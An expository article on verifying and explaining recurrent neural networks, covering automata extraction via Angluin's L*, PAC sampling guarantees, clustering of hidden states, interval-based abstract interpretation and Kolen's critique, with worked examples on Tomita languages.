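# Analysing recurrent neural networks with automata learning and abstract interpretation

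## Recurrent networks as state machines with infinitely many states

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so one fixed set of weights can process inputs of any length. Typical uses are price prediction, translation and text classification. An RNN that gives a yes/no answer at the end of each sequence divides all possible sequences into two sets. There are infinitely many sequences, so testing cannot establish which set each one belongs to. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained networks that classified every training and test example correctly, then found other sequences that some of those networks misclassified.

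Two families of methods try to describe a network's behaviour on all sequences. Automata learning builds a finite state machine to use in place of the network, small enough for a person or a model checker (a program that tests state machines against a specification) to examine. Abstract interpretation analyses the network itself and computes regions certain to contain its hidden states and outputs.

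Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, traces the link between neural networks and finite state machines to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a logical model of nervous activity made of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. That model turned out to be the first finite automaton. Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky gradually dropped the neural vocabulary in the 1950s, and in 1967 Minsky stated that for every finite-state machine there is a neural net that simulates it. Forcada warns against confusing what a kind of network can compute with what it can learn to compute from examples.

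### The simple network and its successors

The simplest recurrent network in common use goes back to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1990. Its update rule is

h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the vector that encodes the t-th input symbol. It is usually one-hot, with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0 elsewhere. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, which then stay fixed. The function tanh maps each coordinate to a value between −1 and 1. The network starts from a fixed vector h_0, and after the last symbol it accepts if a weighted sum of the coordinates of h_t exceeds a threshold. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a spam filter in which the symbols are the words of an email, the output is a score, and the user picks the threshold.

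Later designs change the update rule. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the memory. At each step it multiplies every memory entry by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and then adds new content. Other gates control how much new content enters and how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. The gates are functions of the previous hidden state and the current input. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has only one vector, and each new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a new candidate value. A state space model (SSM) drops the squeezing function between steps and uses a linear rule, h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t. In Mamba, an SSM, the matrices also vary with the current input.

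These differences do not matter for most of what follows. Weiss and colleagues join the LSTM's memory and hidden state into one longer vector and treat the update as a black box. However, an LSTM's memory can grow without limit as a sequence goes on, while an Elman network's hidden state cannot, and this affects the computation of regions.

### Words, finite automata and regular languages

A word is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0110 over the alphabet {0, 1}. The sequence with no symbols is also a word, called the empty word. A language is any set of words, and the language of a network is the set of words it accepts.

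A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It reads a word one symbol at a time, following one transition per symbol, and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it. For example, PARITY, the set of words over {0, 1} with an odd number of 1s, is regular. A DFA for it has two states, "even" (starting) and "odd" (accepting), and switches between them when it reads a 1 but stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

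Two states are enough for PARITY because its prefixes fall into two equivalence classes, a connection that John Myhill and Anil Nerode made into a theorem in 1957. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the language contains both uz and vz or neither of them. In PARITY, the prefixes 1 and 0100 are equivalent because each contains an odd number of 1s and any continuation adds the same number to both. The prefixes 1 and 11 are not equivalent because, with the empty continuation, the language contains only one of them.

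The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many classes, and that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA. If two prefixes lead to the same state of a DFA, every continuation takes the same path from both, so the prefixes are equivalent. A language with k classes therefore needs at least k states, as *Notes on the Myhill-Nerode Theorem* spells out. The other half of the proof builds a DFA whose states are the classes. This works because equivalent prefixes remain equivalent after one more symbol, so each class has exactly one successor for each symbol. Two prefixes may therefore share a state exactly when every continuation puts both of the resulting strings in the language or neither.

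The same test can show that no DFA recognises a language. One example is MAJORITY, the set of words with more 1s than 0s. Appending i zeros to a prefix of i ones gives a tie, which is outside the language, but appending them to a longer prefix of j ones gives a word in the language. Prefixes of ones with different lengths therefore belong to different classes, so there are infinitely many classes.

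Researchers usually test extraction methods on seven regular languages over {0, 1} that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The state counts below include the rejecting state that no continuation can leave, where there is one.

| Tomita language | Words it contains | Inside | Outside | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 1010 | 101 | 3 |
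| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s anywhere after it | 110 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 1001 | 10001 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 011 | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 000 | 00 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 00110 | 1010 | 5 |

These languages are easy targets, though the number of states a language needs is a poor guide to how easily a network learns it. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 hidden coordinates on each language, using words of up to 100 symbols. Six of the networks reached perfect validation accuracy within ten passes over the training data. The network for language 6, which needs only three states, was at 78% after a hundred passes, and they got a perfect one only after repeated training, eventually with different learning-rate settings. This illustrates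 Forcada's distinction, since a GRU that computes language 6 exists but the first attempt at training did not find it.

### When finitely many states suffice

A recurrent network fits the definition of a DFA, except that it has infinitely many states. Its states are vectors of real numbers, h_0 is the starting state, the update rule is the transition function, and the accepting states are the vectors whose score exceeds the threshold. Bollig describes the network as an infinite automaton. Myhill and Nerode's test also applies, so we can merge two hidden states if the network gives the same answer from both after every continuation.

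A network may pass through infinitely many vectors and still have a very simple language. Take a network with a single hidden coordinate, inputs x_t equal to 0 or 1, and the rule

h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + 2 x_t − 1)

with h_0 = 0, and let it accept when h_t is positive. No two words lead to the same hidden state, because each symbol maps different states to different states and the results for the two symbols never overlap. Yet after a 1 the argument of tanh lies above 0.5 and after a 0 it lies below −0.5, whatever came before. The network accepts exactly the words that end in 1, and a two-state DFA does the same.

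Conversely, every regular language has a simple recurrent network that recognises it. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) prove this for networks that use ReLU(y) = max(0, y) in place of tanh. One layer of units cannot compute every automaton's next state directly. For PARITY, it would have to compute the exclusive-or of the current state and the current symbol, which is impossible. The construction therefore assigns a unit to each pair of automaton state and symbol. The unit for state q and symbol a computes ReLU(s_q + x_a − 1), where s_q is 1 if the automaton was in q and 0 otherwise, and x_a is 1 if the symbol is a and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise. At the next step, s_q is the sum of all units whose pair leads to q, which the weight matrix can compute because a sum is linear. PARITY needs four units. On the word 110, the active unit is first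 (even, 1), then (odd, 1), then (even, 0), which leads to "even", so the network rejects.

Whether simple networks recognise only regular languages depends on their weights and activation function. With integer weights and an activation that clips every value to the range from 0 to 1, each coordinate is always 0 or 1, so a network with d coordinates has at most 2^d states besides its starting state. *Recurrent Neural Networks* shows that networks of this kind recognise exactly the regular languages. This result fails for ReLU, because one unit can count the 1s and another the 0s, and an output layer that compares the two recognises MAJORITY, which is not regular. On a computer with fixed-precision numbers, the set of states is finite again, though far too large to list. A trained tanh network or LSTM with real-valued states is not guaranteed to have finitely many states or to recognise a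 regular language. Weiss and colleagues note that a DFA may be unable to represent what a network has learned, because some architectures can count.

### Computing with boxes

Abstract interpretation began as a way to analyse computer programs. A program with a loop may pass through too many values to enumerate. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, replaced the values with simpler properties, wrote equations relating the properties at different points in the program, and approximated the solution in finitely many steps where exact iteration would never end. A recurrent network is a loop whose body is the update rule, so the idea applies to it directly.

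The simplest property is a box, which gives one interval for each coordinate of the hidden state. Abstraction turns a set of vectors into the smallest box around it. Concretisation turns a box into the set of all vectors inside it. Applying abstraction and then concretisation can add vectors to the original set. For example, the smallest box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the unit square, which also contains (1, 0). The join of two boxes is the smallest box that contains both, and an analysis uses it when the hidden state could be in either.

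Each operation of the network then needs a version that works on boxes. For a weighted sum, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) multiplies both ends of each interval by the weight. It takes the smaller product as the new lower end and the larger as the new upper end, because a negative weight swaps the two, and then adds up the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For an increasing function such as tanh, it is enough to apply the function to both ends. The box version of an operation is sound if its output box contains the true result for every vector in the input box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) builds the box version of a whole network by chaining these operations, and the result is sound because each operation is.

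After one symbol, the state of the one-coordinate network above is either tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 or tanh(−1) ≈ −0.762, and the join of these two cases is the interval [−0.762, 0.762]. If the next symbol is a 1, multiplying by 0.5 gives [−0.381, 0.381], adding 2 − 1 gives [0.619, 1.381], and applying tanh gives [0.551, 0.881]. The whole interval is positive, so this single calculation shows that the network accepts both two-symbol words that end in 1. The same method handles words of any length if it starts from [−1, 1], which contains every state of the network. Reading a 1 then leads into [tanh(0.5), tanh(1.5)], or about [0.462, 0.905], so the network accepts every word ending in 1.

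The analysis loses precision because the joined interval [−0.762, 0.762] contains 0, although the network never returns to 0 once it has read a symbol. If the property were "after the first symbol the state stays at least 0.1 away from the threshold", the analysis would report a possible violation that no word produces. Patrick Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* calls such reports false alarms and points out that no tool can avoid them for all programs and properties, because the underlying questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. Richer shapes such as zonotopes and polyhedra reduce false alarms by tracking relations between coordinates, but require more computation.

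### Resemblance and containment

A learned automaton and a box analysis support different conclusions about a network. The automaton agrees with the network on the words or hidden states that the learning procedure examined. Beyond those, agreement is a guess, though often a good one. This is easy to miss when an automaton is called an "abstraction". Weiss and colleagues use the word for an automaton they obtain by dividing the hidden states into regions, but they take each region's transitions from a single sample vector, and other vectors in the region may behave differently. They state that a match between this automaton and the learned one does not guarantee that either equals the network. A sound box analysis produces an over-approximation, which contains everything the network can do and possibly some things it cannot.

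Consider a linear network with one coordinate, h_t = h_(t-1) + x_t, that starts from 0, reads inputs 0 and 1, and accepts as long as h_t is at most 100. An automaton with a single accepting state, which accepts every word, agrees with this network on all of the roughly 2.5 × 10^30 words of up to 100 symbols. A random word of length 150 would expose the error with probability below 1 in 10,000. The interval for h_t after t symbols is [0, t], which proves that the network accepts every word of up to 100 symbols. At length 101 the interval extends past the limit and no longer proves acceptance, and the network does reject the word made of 101 ones.

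## Learning a finite automaton by asking the network questions

A trained network will label any word, even one that appears in no dataset, so a learning algorithm can choose its own examples. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the standard algorithm of this kind, which finds the smallest DFA for an unknown regular language. L* sends two kinds of query to a source of answers called the teacher. A membership query checks whether the language contains a given word. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA recognises the language, and the answer is either yes or a counterexample, which is a word that the DFA and the language classify differently.

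Being able to choose the words helps L* run in polynomial time. When the set of labelled words is fixed, finding the smallest DFA that fits them is NP-complete, as Mayr (2019) points out in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, and no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

### The observation table

L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. The entry for prefix u and suffix z is 1 if the language contains uz and 0 otherwise. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that may become states. The lower part holds every other string formed by appending one symbol to an upper prefix.

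A row applies the Myhill-Nerode test to a prefix using only a finite set of suffixes. Prefixes with different rows must belong to different classes, but equal rows don't prove equivalence, because the table may lack a column that would separate the prefixes.

To build a DFA, L* makes one state for each distinct row in the upper part. The row of the empty prefix is the starting state, and a state accepts if its entry under the empty suffix is 1. From the state of prefix u, the symbol a leads to the state with the same row as ua. This only works if the table meets two conditions:

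- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise some transition has no state to lead to. L* repairs this by moving the unmatched prefix to the upper part and adding its extensions below.
- The table is consistent if upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol follows each of them. Otherwise one state would have two successors for one symbol. If the rows differ after symbol a in column z, L* adds the column az, which separates the two original prefixes.

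Mayr illustrates the first repair with the language of repetitions of ab. The table starts with only the empty prefix in the upper part and only the empty suffix as a column. The empty word is in the language, so its row is 1, but a and b are not, so their rows are 0. No row in the upper part matches theirs, so L* moves a to the upper part and adds aa and ab below.

### A run on Tomita language 4

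Tomita language 4 consists of the binary words that do not contain 000. L* first queries the empty word, 0 and 1, which are all in the language. Every row of the table therefore contains 1, so the table is closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis is a single-state DFA that accepts every word.

Suppose the teacher answers with the counterexample 000. L* adds 000 and all its prefixes to the upper part, which now holds the empty prefix, 0, 00 and 000. The first three have the row 1 and the last has the row 0. This table is not consistent, because 0 and 00 have equal rows, but appending a 0 to each gives 00, which is in the language, and 000, which is not. L* therefore adds the suffix 0 as a column.

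The new column separates 00 from 0, but the empty prefix and 0 still have equal rows. Appending a 0 to each gives the prefixes 0 and 00, which now differ in the column 0. L* therefore adds the suffix 00, and the table becomes:

| Prefix | Part | Empty suffix | Suffix 0 | Suffix 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | upper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | upper | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | upper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | upper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
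| 1 | lower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | lower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | lower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0000 | lower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | lower | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper part has four distinct rows, and every lower row matches one of them. The four states correspond to "the word does not end in 0", "it ends in one 0", "it ends in two 0s" and "000 has occurred". The resulting automaton is the smallest DFA for the language, so the teacher answers yes to the second equivalence query. The run used membership queries on 19 different words.

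L* halts on every regular language. Different rows belong to different classes, so a language with n classes produces at most n distinct rows. Each counterexample adds at least one new row, because otherwise L* would rebuild the automaton that the counterexample refuted. At most n − 1 hypotheses can therefore be wrong. The running time is polynomial in n and in the length of the longest counterexample, so long counterexamples slow the algorithm down.

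### A network in the teacher's place

Weiss and colleagues used a trained network as the teacher for L*. To answer a membership query, they ran the network on the word and read off its decision, which takes one state update per symbol. Membership queries require no access to the weights or hidden states.

Equivalence queries are much harder to answer. A program can easily compare two DFAs by following both at once, because it will meet only finitely many pairs of states. No program can go through a network's hidden states in this way, and each run of the network shows only whether it accepts one word.

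Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives a substitute that needs only membership queries. The user fixes a probability distribution over words, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the algorithm draws

r_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

words, rounded up, and compares the hypothesis with the network on each. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the algorithm stops and returns the hypothesis.

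The formula for r_i keeps the probability of ever accepting a bad hypothesis at or below δ, however many equivalence queries the run needs. A hypothesis is bad if it disagrees with the network on a random word with probability at least ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with the network on one random word with probability at most 1 − ε, and on all r_i independent words in the i-th query with probability at most (1 − ε)^(r_i), which is at most δ/2^i. Over all queries, these bounds add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

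With ε = δ = 0.01 and i = 1, the sample is 100 × (4.605 + 0.693), or 530 words. Each later query needs about 69 more words than the one before, and ten queries together use about 8,400. Raising confidence by making δ ten times smaller adds only 230 words to each test, whereas making ε ten times smaller multiplies the size of every test by ten.

### What "probably approximately correct" promises

An automaton learned this way is probably approximately correct (PAC), a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" means that the automaton and the network disagree on a random word with probability below ε. "Probably" means that the procedure produces such an automaton with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds only for words drawn from the same distribution as the test words.

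*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) describes a common way to draw words, which is to stop with a fixed probability p before each symbol and otherwise append a random symbol. The average length is then 1/p − 1, or 99 for p = 0.01. The network doesn't determine the right value of p, and real inputs rarely look like random strings.

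The choice of test distribution can make the PAC guarantee almost meaningless. Suppose the test words for Tomita language 4 all have 100 symbols, each chosen by a fair coin. Only about 1 in 3,800 of them avoids 000. An automaton that rejects everything is then approximately correct for ε = 0.01, although it is wrong about every word in the language. L* would not produce that automaton, since it first queries the empty word, but the PAC guarantee alone does not exclude it.

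### Networks whose language is not regular

The argument that L* halts assumes finitely many classes. A network that recognises MAJORITY has infinitely many, so every hypothesis misclassifies some word, and the table may keep growing as long as testing turns up counterexamples. Mayr and Yovine (2018) adapted L* to networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, limiting the number of states and the length of the words in membership queries. When a run reaches either limit, it returns its last hypothesis.

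That hypothesis failed its last test, so the usual promise does not apply. Mayr works out what remains. If the automaton and the network disagreed on k of the r words in the test, then with confidence 1 − δ their true rate of disagreement is below

(1/(r − k)) (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ))

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of r. For example, with ε = δ = 0.05 the tenth test uses 199 words. Three disagreements are an observed rate of 1.5%, and the formula guarantees a rate below about 8.7%. The automaton misses the 5% target but still comes with a usable bound.

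Mayr also warns that there may be no DFA that meets the PAC condition for a given network. Strictly, one always exists once the distribution is fixed, because finitely many words carry more than 1 − ε of the probability and a DFA can store the right answer for each. But the list of words can be too long to be practical. For binary words with an average length of 99 and ε = 0.01, it would have more than 10^137 entries. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) derives bounds on the number of samples by assuming that the necessary automaton grows at a moderate rate as the permitted error shrinks. Whether it does depends on both the network and the distribution.

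Mayr tried the bounded algorithm on LSTMs. One network had learned its simple target language perfectly, and all 100 runs recovered the target's DFA. A second network had learned so badly that it disagreed with its target on 43% of test words. With a limit of ten states, all 20 runs on this network reached the limit, but every automaton they returned disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of test words. These automata had 11 to 13 states because the algorithm checks the limit only after building a hypothesis.

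The results also varied widely between runs. Those 20 runs produced six different automata. On another badly trained network, with a limit of 12 symbols per query, 20 runs produced 11 different automata with 4 to 27 states, and all of them missed the 5% target. The runs differed only in their random test words and therefore in their counterexamples. Anyone using such an automaton to explain the network should at least repeat the extraction to see whether it produces the same automaton.

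Mayr's last experiment used a model of an online shop, in which a word is a sequence of actions such as opening a session, adding a product to the cart and buying. The network made one error on 16,000 test words. It also incorrectly accepted a sequence in which a customer empties the cart and then buys. Most of the learned automata rejected that sequence. A reader of the automaton Mayr prints would wrongly conclude that the network rejects buying from an emptied cart.

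### Small errors and systematic ones

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, examined this smoothing effect using random DFAs, mostly with 20 to 60 states and alphabets of 3 to 20 symbols. They disturbed each DFA and ran a later variant of L* by Kearns and Vazirani on the disturbed version, to see whether the learned automaton was closer to the original DFA than the disturbed version was. They used sampling in place of equivalence queries, with ε = δ = 0.005 and at most 250 rounds. The test words had an average length of 99.

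The simplest disturbance flips the answer for each word with a small probability. The flip is permanent, so repeating a query gives the same answer. For 50 DFAs, the average results were:

| Share of answers flipped | Words on which the learned automaton and the original DFA disagree |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

At 1% noise, the learned automata were twelve times worse than the noisy source, while at 0.1% the algorithm removed nearly all the noise. The turning point was near 0.25%, where the learned automata were on average worse than the noisy source in this experiment but better in a later one. Higher noise levels probably do damage because one flipped answer in the table can make two equivalent prefixes look different, and the algorithm then creates a state that should not exist. The sizes in the later experiment fit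 this explanation, with the automata averaging 183 states at 1% noise and 67 at 0.1%.

Adding noise to the input gave similar results. In this test, the noisy source had a small probability of replacing each symbol with a different one before the original DFA read the word. The algorithm removed most of the noise when fewer than about 0.2% of answers changed, and amplified it at higher levels. With 0.1% of answers flipped, the learned automata were about nine to eleven times closer to the original than the noisy source was for average word lengths of 99 and 199, but only about twice as close for lengths of 9 and 999.

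A systematic disturbance had a different effect. Ye and colleagues gave each symbol a whole-number value and made the disturbed version also accept every word whose running total ended at zero or below. On 160 DFAs, the learned automata were on average no closer to the original than the disturbed version was at any noise level, even when the disturbance affected only 0.025% of words. They were closer to the disturbed version than to the original, because the algorithm had started to learn the running total.

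Ye and colleagues conclude that the algorithm performs better when the noise has less structure. To support this, they prove that randomly flipping answers almost surely produces a language that no computer program can enumerate. But the proof holds for every flipping probability strictly between 0 and 1, including the 1% at which the algorithm failed badly, so a lack of structure cannot fully explain how well the algorithm performs. They leave tests on recurrent networks to future work.

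This robustness has a drawback for analysing networks, because a surrogate automaton should reproduce the network, including its mistakes. The study instead counts a run as successful if it recovers the original DFA. At 0.1% noise, the learned automata disagreed with the noisy source on 0.103% of words, so they reproduced almost none of its deviations. If a network's errors are rare and scattered, as in the online shop, L* with sampling will probably return an automaton with fewer errors than the network. Systematic errors are more likely to show up in the automaton.

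### Rare words that matter

Random tests are weakest when a hypothesis is wrong on only a few words. *Queries and Concept Learning* gives an extreme case, the language whose only member is one binary word of length n. Its smallest DFA has n + 2 states, but any algorithm limited to membership queries and yes-or-no equivalence queries needs 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case. For n = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion queries to learn a DFA with 42 states. L* avoids this search only if an equivalence query returns the word as a counterexample, and a test that samples words at random can find it only by chance.

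Nested brackets are a more natural example of the same problem. Suppose a network reads words made of the letters a to z and the brackets ( and ), and accepts exactly those whose brackets balance. Suppose also that L* has built an automaton that tracks the nesting depth correctly up to ten and rejects anything deeper, including balanced words that the network accepts. L*'s table can still be closed and consistent, because no column yet contains the eleven closing brackets that would reveal the mistake.

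If each symbol is equally likely and words have an average length of 99, only about one random word in a million opens eleven levels of brackets and then closes them all, because most symbols are letters. The first 530-word test would reveal the error about once in 2,000 attempts. A test would need about 4.5 million words to have a 99% chance of revealing it. An automaton that tracks only two levels of nesting is wrong on about one random word in 210, so with a tolerance of 1% it already counts as approximately correct.

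Sampling words with many brackets would help, but a user would only think to do this if they already suspected that nesting matters. Weiss and colleagues instead use the network's hidden states to look for counterexamples.

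## Grouping hidden states into the states of an automaton

Extraction from hidden states is older than the use of L* on networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had noticed that the hidden vectors of a small network trained on a regular language tend to cluster, and that the clusters resemble the states of a DFA. If each cluster is a state, extraction only has to find the clusters and record which symbol leads from one to another.

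### Cutting the space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used second-order networks, which in effect have a separate weight matrix for each input symbol. Every hidden coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the range of each of the d coordinates into q equal intervals. This divides the space into q^d cells, each of which may become a state.
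2. Make the cell that contains h_0 the starting state, with h_0 as its representative.
3. From a state's representative, feed the network each symbol in turn and note the cell that the new vector falls in. If the search has not visited that cell before, the cell becomes a new state and the new vector becomes its representative. Otherwise, record the transition and discard the vector.
4. Continue breadth-first, shortest words first, until every state has a transition for every symbol.
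5. Let a state accept if the network accepts at its representative, then minimise the automaton.

The search always halts because there are finitely many cells. In an example with two coordinates and q = 3, it visited six of the nine cells, and minimising the resulting automaton gave the DFA for Tomita language 4.

Step 3 can fail because it uses the first vector found in a cell to determine the behaviour of the whole cell. The earlier one-coordinate network h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + 2 x_t − 1), which accepts exactly the words that end in 1, is an example. Its values lie between −1 and 1, so q = 2 splits the range at 0. If the boundary value 0 belongs to the upper cell, the starting vector 0 represents that cell, and the cell becomes a rejecting state because 0 is not positive. Reading a 1 leads to 0.762, which is in the same cell, so the search discards it. The lower cell also rejects, so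 the extracted automaton rejects every word. With q = 3, the starting vector is the only reachable vector in the middle cell, and the search finds a correct automaton.

Omlin and Giles therefore try q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the first automaton that classifies every training word correctly. In their experiments this was also the smallest such automaton. They tested the rule on a random ten-state DFA, training 25 networks with eight hidden coordinates on each of five training sets. The average error rates on random words of 1,000 symbols were:

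| Training words | Network | First consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

These errors are measured against the original DFA, so they do not measure the automaton's fidelity to the network. In the first row, the automaton is almost always right and the network is wrong on 4.59% of words, so the two must disagree on at least 4.5%. The method recovers the language behind the training data well, but the automaton does not reproduce most of the network's mistakes on long words.

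The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A network with 50 hidden units has 2^50 cells (about 10^15) at q = 2 and about 7 × 10^23 at q = 3. The search was still feasible for eight coordinates because it visits only the cells it reaches, not the whole grid. But a single cluster that straddles the cut in 20 coordinates can spread over 2^20 cells, about a million, and the search must explore each one it reaches before minimisation can merge them.

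### Clusters and prefix trees

Clustering avoids this growth by fitting the regions to the vectors that the network actually produces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. They run the network on a set of words, collect the hidden vector after every symbol, and group the vectors with k-means, which places k centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then count the transitions between clusters, keep the more frequent ones, and minimise the resulting automaton.

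The automaton has at most k states, however many coordinates the network has. But the user has to choose k, and counting transitions can hide a bad choice. If 60 of the 100 vectors in a cluster go to one cluster on reading a 0 and the other 40 go to a different one, the cluster probably mixes two states, but the automaton shows only the transition made by the 60. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, warn that limiting the number of clusters may lower fidelity, perhaps even on the training set.

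In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) start with an automaton that has too many states and merge similar ones. They run the network on a few hundred short words and build a prefix tree, which has one state for each prefix and records whether the network accepts it. The tree accepts no word outside the sample. They then merge two states if the network gives the same answer at both and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. The merged state keeps the transitions of both.

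Merging states creates loops, which let the automaton handle new words. For Tomita language 2, which consists of repetitions of 10, the word 1010 produces a chain of five states. If the vectors after 10 and 1010 are nearly parallel, merging those two states turns the end of the chain into a loop, and the automaton then accepts 101010 and every longer repetition.

On this language, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty word, while κ = 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimisation removed. Merrill and Tsilivis justify a small κ by noting that the coordinates of trained tanh networks tend towards −1 or 1. If every coordinate were exactly −1 or 1, two different vectors with 100 coordinates would have a cosine of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 would never merge them.

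With 300 sample words and κ = 0.01, state merging recovered the right DFA for Tomita languages 1 to 6 in all five runs. It did so for language 7 in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six languages, but on language 7 it produced a one-state automaton with 57% accuracy.

### Do clusters match true states?

Cells, clusters and merging all group hidden vectors by closeness instead of using the Myhill-Nerode test, which compares what happens after every continuation. They assume that vectors are close exactly when they have the same future. If vectors with the same future lie far apart, the automaton gets redundant states, which minimisation can remove. But grouping nearby vectors that have different futures makes the automaton disagree with the network on some inputs.

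Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested both on 1,350 networks. They trained Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 regular languages whose smallest automata they knew, and kept the networks with at least 80% accuracy. They ran each network alongside its automaton on 2,000 words, which gave about 10,000 hidden vectors, each labelled with the true state. They then clustered the vectors without the labels and measured how far each cluster mixed states. For a cluster in which a share p_q of the vectors belongs to state q, the ambiguity is

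−Σ p_q log p_q

with the number of states as the base of the logarithm. It is 0 for a cluster with a single state and 1 for an even mixture of all states. With four states, a cluster divided equally between two of them scores 0.5.

The hidden states nearly always contained the information about the true state. Logistic regression, trained on the labels and limited to linear boundaries, separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Finding the states without labels was harder. K-means did well only with at least four times as many clusters as the automaton had states, so the networks were representing single states by several clusters. With eight times as many, every cluster was pure in 58% of the networks, and the average ambiguity was only 0.018, although the worst case was 0.67.

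Mean shift, another clustering method, found pure clusters in almost every network, but sometimes by making 1,500 clusters out of about 2,500 vectors. Clusters that small are almost bound to be pure, and they simplify very little. GRUs gave the purest clusters and Elman networks with ReLU gave the most mixed, possibly because ReLU's values have no upper bound. In the networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose.

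These results support clustering for well-trained networks on small regular languages, but the training words had at most 15 symbols. Muškardin and colleagues also set the number of clusters from the size of the true automaton, which someone analysing an unknown network would not know. They advise against relying on clustering alone in safety-critical applications.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argued that the finite machines returned by extraction can be illusions. One of his arguments concerns networks in which nearby vectors move apart. He built a network with no input and three hidden units, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. After ten steps all of them still gave the same output, but by step 17 some gave A and others B, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region in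 which the network moves.

A simpler rule with the same property doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. The output is A when the number is below one half and B otherwise. If the range is divided into 1,024 equal cells, all numbers in a cell produce the same next ten outputs, but their eleventh can differ. Smaller cells only delay the point at which the outputs can differ. The extracted machine's transitions therefore appear random, although the system is deterministic.

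Kolen also argues that the kind of machine an observer finds can depend on how the observer divides the space. He imagines dots that rotate at different speeds, and an observer who notes at regular intervals whether a dot is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. No DFA recognises the language of all such runs, because it would have to count, but a context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested brackets, can generate it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, no context-free grammar can generate the resulting language, even though the dots move as before.

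This second argument has less force against a network that accepts or rejects words. The boundary between accepting and rejecting vectors is part of the network, so the observer cannot move it. The network's language is therefore the same however an extraction method cuts the space, and a bad cut gives an automaton that gets this language wrong. In practice, it can be hard to tell which automaton is right. Omlin and Giles used q = 3, 6 and 8 to extract different minimised automata from one network, and all three classified the 1,000 training words correctly.

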